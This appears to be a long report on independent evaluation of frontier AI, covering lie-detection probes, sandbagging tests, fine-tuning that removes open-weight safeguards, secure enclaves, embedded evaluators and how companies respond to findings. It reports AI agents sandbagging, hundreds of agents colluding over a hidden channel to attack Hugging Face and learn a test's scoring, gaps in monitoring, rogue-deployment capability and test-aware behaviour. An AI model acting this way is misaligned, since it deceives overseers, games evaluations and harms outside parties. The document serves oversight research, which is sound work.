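Other features make planted behaviours harder to find. AISI's red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they could do so without writing out a plan that a tester might read. A model that came to sandbag through its own reasoning might leave such a plan in its chain of thought.

Training a habit into a model can also damage the model in ways that make internal tools look worse. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models with planted habits using the logit lens, a tool that translates activations from partway through a model into likely words. The tool revealed the habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An undamaged commercial model might therefore be easier to read than some of the models researchers test their tools on.

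A tool that works very well in one experiment may fail on a slightly different problem. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models. They varied the size of the probe, how much of the model it could access and the number of training transcripts. The researchers measured the chance that a probe would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, where guessing would give 0.50.

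The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no activations, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer near the output, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give a tester most of the benefit of access to activations while exposing only a small part of the model's workings, if the lies the tester is looking for are like those in the experiment.

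The average score for probes with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. More transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie. A real tester doesn't know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well these probes would work on a new product.

The same researchers found that the value of deeper access depends on the question. Extra queries helped testers more than access to internals when they estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, because that difference shows in the outputs. The classifier's yes-or-no answers, however many testers collected, were useless for detecting a developer who swapped in the response to a different input. Testers detected the swap better when they could also see the underlying scores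 and activations.

Testers are less likely to be misled by a tool if they first try it on a known case. In the sandbagging contest, the blue team told each model to underperform and checked whether the deception probe responded. This check exposed a faulty probe on Oak. But the team had no good way to correct for probes that reacted to double negatives, and it gave too little weight to a correct probe result on Cedar.

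### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use every method in these experiments without the developer's permission. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small add-on instead of changing all the weights, which takes far fewer computing resources.

The same freedom lets a malicious user remove the safeguards. Suppose an open-weight model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. That figure describes what a casual user would experience, but it is a poor guide to what someone could get by spending a day fine-tuning the refusals away. A tester needs to know how well the model performs after such changes and how much work the changes take. The developer also can't ban an abusive user who runs the model on their own computers.

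Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include altering the models. OpenAI did test altered versions of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models on practical biology questions relevant to weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

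Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, with limited success. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites work in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. Even if a developer really removes a piece of knowledge from a model, a user may be able to put it back by including it in the prompt. In experiments by Che and colleagues, only one unlearning method resisted most fine-tuning, and it left the model barely able to write fluently.

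Tests of altered models are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks. It measures both how harmful a model becomes after an attack and how useful it remains. Usefulness matters because an attack that removes all refusals but ruins the model poses little danger.

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. If a tester finds a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model, but no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore suggests releasing models in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use a model through limited access before publishing the weights. Some closed models, like open-weight ones, also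 need tests on altered versions, because customers can fine-tune them through an API.

### Access without handing over the weights

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct parts of it. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan an attack, and a tester who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

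Most white-box methods don't require the tester to have a copy of the weights. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let testers request activations or fine-tuning through a special API that limits and logs what they do. Testers can also work on the company's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be more secure than a remote connection for tests of dangerous capabilities.

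These arrangements protect the company better than the tester. If the company runs the fine-tuning, for example, the tester has to trust that it used the right model and data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that would let a customer check this without seeing the weights. The company first publishes a digital fingerprint of the original model, and secure hardware checks the training and the outputs against it.

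Testers also want to keep their questions out of the company's training data. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried to protect both sides with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint, approves the code and sends its secret material encrypted. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the results both sides have agreed to.

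The team, half of whom work at Google, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on questions that no model had seen before. The outside evaluator AVERI graded the answers. In earlier measurements, such enclaves added less than 5% computing overhead.

The pilot still required considerable trust in Google, which owned the model, provided the cloud computers, and ran the services that signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything that ran. The evaluators only sent questions and graded answers, so the pilot showed how to keep a black-box test secret but didn't show that an enclave can support fine-tuning or probes on a commercial model. The largest models would also need many connected machines instead of one.

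Technical protection doesn't reduce the demands on staff time and may add to them. In the enclave pilot, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person at each company to reduce the burden. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies a gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those that companies have put in place.

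## Case reports from evaluators working inside AI companies

Even evaluators with full access to a finished model miss the months of development before it. During that time, staff may spend weeks using earlier versions to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

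The article gives three reasons why the problem goes beyond one incident. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. For example, a model with bad aims might run on the company's computers without permission (a "rogue deployment") or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after an alert. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than at other times.

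These reasons call for different remedies. Testers could address much of the first by getting earlier checkpoints through an API, as METR has done with some internal models. A model can still recognise a test when the tester works in the developer's offices, although records of the model's ordinary work there would help. The second reason is the strongest argument for placing a tester inside the company, because a tester can't examine its alerts, permissions or staff through an API.

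An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* defines the evaluator's access as the same access to systems, documents and people that an employee doing similar risk assessments would have. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, and the practice began in AI in March 2026.

### METR's pilot at Anthropic and its report on four companies

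AI companies run software that monitors their own agents and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. In the March pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise it ran at OpenAI with one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. In both exercises, the testers found previously unknown weaknesses that could have let an agent's misbehaviour go unnoticed.

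Exercises like these show that monitoring has gaps, but not how much misbehaviour it catches. A monitor might catch nearly every careless agent and still miss an expert who has three weeks to study it. One person examining part of a system also can't vouch for the rest of the company. Later that year, for example, Anthropic was slow to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the research into whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside these companies. The main conclusion, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, was that models at all four companies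 had all three for "minimal rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power.

This finding is about what models could do and doesn't mean that METR found such a deployment under way. The word "minimal" also matters, because an agent that briefly runs an unauthorised program is much less dangerous than one that staff can't shut down. Motive is probably the hardest part to establish. Testers can measure whether a model can start a program and look for holes in a company's controls, but they have to infer motive from the model's behaviour and written reasoning, both of which may change when the model suspects a test.

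METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence the public version could use. This arrangement let METR study four competitors without revealing one company's secrets to another. It also gave each company some control over how well the public could judge the findings about that company.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating why its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

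An outsider running one agent at a time would have had little chance of discovering this behaviour, because it involved hundreds of agents sharing information through an unintended channel, and the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

The investigators still could not query the model involved, so they couldn't repeat the situation with one detail changed. To test whether the agents attacked in order to learn about the scoring, they could have explained the scoring to a new group of agents and seen whether fewer of them attacked. AISI later made this kind of comparison by varying the instructions in its simulations with GPT-6 Astra. Without such an experiment, the explanation for the Hugging Face attack is based on what the agents did and wrote at the time.

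The team also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and had too much material to read. Reading the records of 1,200 agents at 15 minutes each would take one person 300 hours, but six eight-hour days total only 48. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The broad account of what happened is probably sound because many agents' records bear on it, but exact counts and judgements about motive call for more caution.

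This case supports Apollo's claim that testing a finished model would have come too late. It is weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented the break-in, since the investigators arrived afterwards. The monitoring exercises are stronger evidence that evaluators can help prevent incidents, because they gave the companies a chance to fix weaknesses beforehand.

### The September pledges and METR's access to Anthropic

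The break-in put pressure on the companies to admit outside evaluators. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman then promised, on 12 September, that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. OpenAI then published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

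On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The six team members received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

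Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this information and publish their conclusions with the evidence they can share. Because the public can't see all the evidence, it has to rely more on the evaluators' judgement.

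METR's other work for Anthropic that month had a much narrower basis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of that report. The reviewers had agreed to the work before the new access began, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed before publication. Because the terms differed, it helps to check which ones applied to a given METR report on Anthropic from this period.

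### The assessment of 5 November

METR's first major report from its deeper access at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research leaves less time to build new tests before the next model arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly 27 person-weeks, compared with three for the March pilot. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

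METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In its opening summary, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

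Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main measurement, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The latest year therefore brought about 23 months of progress at the old rate by the main estimate, but only about 17 months by the broader one. METR suggested that the two estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

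Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any findings depended on them. A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

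### What a reader can still check

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is good evidence that progress on the index sped up, but it is too wide to show whether the rate had passed two. The answer also depends on how METR does the analysis, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9.

Outsiders can also compare the trend with public data by plotting the benchmark scores of released Claude models by date and seeing whether progress sped up after October 2025. This would be useful, but it would leave out models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

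The cause of the speedup in progress is much harder to check. METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Someone who thinks extra computing power explains more of the change would need Anthropic's computing and training data to test the idea, and these are among the things it says it can't publish. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

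The forecast is also difficult to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and complains about Anthropic's redactions on this point. Readers who accept that METR saw no bottleneck may still not know how hard one would have been to detect.

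*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compared METR's published findings with Anthropic's own policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI could plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, so other readers can follow her reasoning from the same published documents.

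Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the change.

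METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

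The public statement accurately described the central estimate but left out the fact that most readers would have wanted to know. With so much uncertainty, 1.97 and 2 are practically the same. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The published disagreement is some reassurance that the redactions did not simply remove unwelcome findings.

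### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Together, the pilots cover more of the development process than any earlier case did, but each is limited in scope.

Apollo Research has the most ambitious brief. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. It will also study whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, and records from its monitoring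 systems (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Within the agreed limits, METR will set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did during training. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

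*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter assignment, in which Transluce's staff will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. It also decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which ones it refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

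Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), will analyse models during training and help find faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but a team that helps a company fix its training is less able to judge the result independently.

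Critics say these arrangements fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed, but they may be less frank if the company knows about the conversation.

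OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Even if this is true, it may not meet Altman's pledge, because deep access to some tools and models is different from an employee's access.

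The evaluators' own descriptions largely support the critics. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Both still consider the work worthwhile, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz also welcomes the pilots. He thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House accord on outside evaluation that AI companies signed, but not Altman's earlier and stronger promise, and the published terms seem to support his view.

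OpenAI has some legitimate reasons for caution. Evaluators inside a company come across secrets they weren't looking for, and they can become targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information. These risks justify controls on devices and files, but they are a weaker reason to restrict whom an evaluator can talk to once the company has approved that person to work in its offices.

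### Who controls the published report

Companies usually see a report before the public does, but their power to change it has varied. In June, for example, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Work in 2026 | The company's control over publication | What the evaluators could publish about those limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR disclosed the requirement |
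| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication | METR disclosed the veto and said that Anthropic had made no redactions |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
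| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

An important advantage of the later terms is that the evaluator can disclose redactions, so readers know to be cautious. A hidden redaction could make a partial account look complete. Transluce will also document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

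Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what it learns from conversations. Suppose an employee mentions that staff routinely ignore a certain kind of alert. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the alert records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing gossip as a finding, but it gives OpenAI an advantage whenever the only evidence is what people say.

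The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the purpose of embedding evaluators in companies. A major reason to embed them is that some dangers arise before release, yet Transluce's public report can discuss only released models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version and can act on it, but the public will have no direct way to tell whether the committee ignored a serious warning.

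### Access is not evidence

Having evaluators work inside a company proves very little about the safety of its models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the practice "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has similarly said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

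Apollo builds each assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or disprove. One of the claims in its OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To establish this, Apollo would need more than permission to search the records. It would also need to know how many sessions they cover, which ones are missing, and how often its search method detects subversion. It could test the method by adding known examples of subversion to the records and counting how many the method finds.

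Suppose Apollo examined 10,000 randomly chosen sessions with a perfect method and found no subversion. The upper bound on the rate, at 95% confidence, would be about 0.03%. At a company with a million sessions a day, that would allow up to 300 cases a day. If the method caught only half of all cases, the bound would double. A reader would learn far more from these figures than from the statement that Apollo had "employee-like access", and OpenAI could probably let Apollo publish them without revealing what was in the sessions.

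### What public access might have shown

No one outside the companies could have made some of the findings in these cases. The clearest examples are the weaknesses in internal monitoring, the messages between OpenAI's agents, and the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report. Questioning a released model, however extensively, would not have revealed them. Hugging Face could have found signs of the attack in its own systems, but it would not have seen how the agents organised it.

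Testers without internal access could have investigated parts of other findings. A tester with an API account can build a simulated network and see whether a released model attacks outsiders to complete a task. AISI's test of Astra used this design, though with some filters switched off. A similar test before July might have shown that OpenAI's released models had this tendency. It would not have shown that hundreds of agents in an unfinished system could find each other and act together, unless the tester had thought to simulate that too.

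Outsiders can likewise do only part of the assessment in the Frontier Risk Report. They can test whether released models have the skills for a rogue deployment and look for signs of a motive in simulations, but they can't judge whether a model would have the opportunity, because that depends on the particular company's permissions, monitoring and staff. Even their findings about skills may be out of date, because the models inside a company are often more capable than the ones it sells.

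Public benchmark scores might also have shown that Anthropic's models were improving faster, perhaps only a few months later than METR's internal data did. But the scores could not have shown how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research, or that in August Anthropic privately thought it plausible that the speed-up already exceeded a factor of two.

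## Counts of outside testing and of how companies respond

Case reports cover a handful of arrangements at a few companies, so they can't show how often companies act on what outsiders find. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues try to count how often this happens. They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

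The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

For those 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. This meant a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed. They found such a response in 25 cases and none in the other 154 (86%).

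Governments did little more. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

### What the 86% can support

A company may fix a fault without announcing it or crediting the tester. AISI's red team, for example, reports jailbreaks to companies privately, and the companies tell the team what they have fixed. Such a fix would not count as a response unless the company described it publicly and linked it to the finding. Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed account of a new filter could help people get around it.

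If companies silently fixed half of the 154 faults, they acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, instead of 14%. Public documents can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Errors of judgement matter less. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a risk is significant or a remedy proportionate. But if a second team decided that one in ten of the 154 findings had received an adequate public response after all, the share without one would still be 78%.

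Some of the missing responses may also be defensible. The company may have already withdrawn the model, or it may dispute the finding, as Anthropic did with the claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies. A company that learned of a fault from a report at the end of August 2026 had less than 12 weeks to respond before the study came out.

Other omissions could make companies look better than they are. A documented remedy may not work. The study also covers only published findings, and some agreements include an exit clause that lets the developer keep bad ones private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that such a clause can reduce disclosure to a statement that the review occurred. Findings can stay private even without one. OpenAI says that some results from government testers stay internal because the testers prefer it.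 Outsiders cannot tell whether companies act on unpublished findings more or less often than on published ones.

The 86% figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually can't verify a company's response to a serious finding, but much weaker evidence that companies ignore the findings. The Belfer Center study similarly concludes that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

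### Telling silence from inaction

To tell the two apart, researchers would need a record of each finding: when the company received it, whether the company accepted or disputed it, what the company changed, and whether the fault remained. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a process that would produce most of this record. The company would give the evaluator and an oversight body a written account of what it did and why. The evaluator would then retest the product in the settings where people use it and check that the correction had not caused related problems.

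Outsiders could do some of this now by repeating old tests on current products. If a jailbreak still works, the company hasn't fixed it. If it no longer works, the company may have responded, or a new model may just happen to resist it.

An experiment could estimate how much reporting flaws makes them more likely to disappear. Testers who found 190 similar flaws could report a randomly chosen half immediately and hold back the rest for three months. If 60% of the reported flaws had disappeared by then, against 40% of the others, reporting probably raised the share by about 20 percentage points. Groups of 95 would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Testers could do this only with minor flaws, because holding back a dangerous one for an experiment would be hard to defend.

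### How much outside testing companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

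Outside testing makes up three of the six indicators under "risk assessment" and has no separate grade. In that category, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got C+, Meta got D+, xAI got D−, and the other four companies got F. The evidence behind the grades is more useful. The table compares it with the Future of Life Institute's 2025 edition by counting the organisations that companies said had tested their flagship model before release.

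| Company | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nine (GPT-5) | Seven (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | None disclosed (Llama 4 Maverick) | Eight (Muse Spark) |
| Google DeepMind | Some, unnamed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Three named (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | Two (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | One (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| xAI | Some, unnamed (Grok 4) | None disclosed (Grok 4.1) |
| Z.ai | One (GLM-4.6) | None (GLM-5) |
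| DeepSeek | None disclosed (R1) | None disclosed (V4) |
| Alibaba Cloud | None disclosed (Qwen3-Max) | None disclosed (Qwen 3.5 Max) |
| Mistral | Not covered | None disclosed (Mistral Large 3) |

The number of testers is a crude measure of outside testing because testers' access and roles differ. Anthropic's single tester, AISI, could read the model's full chain of thought, while some of Meta's eight helped to design and interpret biological tests. The count also depends on who qualifies as an outsider. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes independent evaluation from "second-party" evaluation, which the developer contracts. OpenAI listed only CAISI, AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, and METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of capacity. Counting only independent testers could therefore reduce OpenAI's total from seven to two.

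Z.ai's change may be partly due to wording. In 2025 it named a Chinese government academy that had tested its model for "general safety issues". The 2026 survey asked about independent organisations that had tested for dangerous capabilities, and Z.ai answered that it had commissioned none. Both answers could be true of the same testing. xAI didn't return the 2026 survey, so it disclosed less, but it didn't necessarily have less testing done.

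OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed that the outside tester with the longest access had between two and three weeks, or at most 15 working days. Charnock and colleagues recommend 20 working days even for minor updates. Google's figure the year before was three to five weeks. OpenAI also said that outside testers finished after its own staff had begun using the model widely, whereas Meta's outside testers finished before its staff were doing so.

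A company can also have outsiders check its safety tests. The 2026 index found no mention of such a review for any of the nine flagship models. OpenAI does list methodology reviews as one of the three forms its outside testing takes, but the example it describes in detail concerned gpt-oss, and the index covered GPT-5.5. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report came after the index's cut-off.

### Developers that do not invite testers

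A model with a blank in the table may still have been tested. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and FAR.AI tested the later Grok 4.5. Neither test required the company to disclose anything. Moonshot isn't in the index, although the British and American institutes jointly assessed its Kimi K3.

Developers such as DeepSeek and xAI miss out on outside tests that need their help. Outsiders can download DeepSeek's weights, but they can't read the company's safety tests or learn what it did with a finding. xAI serves Grok through its own products, so outsiders usually have only black-box access to it.

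Rewards for reporting flaws follow a similar pattern. The index found no public reward programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The index's summary says Meta's rewards cover catastrophic risks, but its evidence sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI practices, also found a divide between leading companies and the rest. Between 2025 and 2026, the leaders made "significant" progress on sharing data about how people use AI, while others made "limited" progress. It concluded that even with the leaders' data, the public doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

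### Risk areas with little outside testing

Among the four companies that disclosed outside tests in 2026, coverage varied by subject.

| Risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological or chemical weapons | None disclosed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | None disclosed | None for GPT-5.5 | Sabotage only | None disclosed |
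| Manipulation of people | None disclosed | None disclosed | Yes | None disclosed |

A "yes" means that at least one outside group did some work in that area, however brief. Each entry describes one model at one point in the year. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists later evaluations in partnership with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mental health is missing from the table because none of the four companies named it as a separate area for outside testers. In 2025, Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 for "psychosocial harms". One of the index's reviewers thought companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and were out of touch with real risks, including deaths. Outsiders such as Transluce and Mpathic have partly filled this gap themselves, but doing the same for automated AI research would be much harder.

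The index also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its 2026 flagship. Anthropic had run trials on the earlier Opus 4.6, and a laboratory trial with novices had used models from several developers. Readers have to infer from benchmarks how much the newest models would help a person.

### Products with little outside testing

Agents are less well covered than the models they run on. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 deployed agents, using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. They looked for 45 items of information on each agent and found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). The missing entries were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems.

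The researchers found no third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also do well in the Future of Life Institute's index.

One page of the AI Agent Index website says that the 23 agents "have no third-party testing", while the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says that their developers provide no data from such testing. The second statement is better supported, because a search of public information can't rule out a private test.

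Many of these agents run on a model that another company built and tested. Those tests don't cover the permissions and tools that the agent adds, though the agent's developer might reasonably point to the tests. The AI Agent Index warns that this layering fragments responsibility.

### What companies promise to do with results

Testers can judge a company's response more easily if the company said in advance what it would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored such promises in the frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

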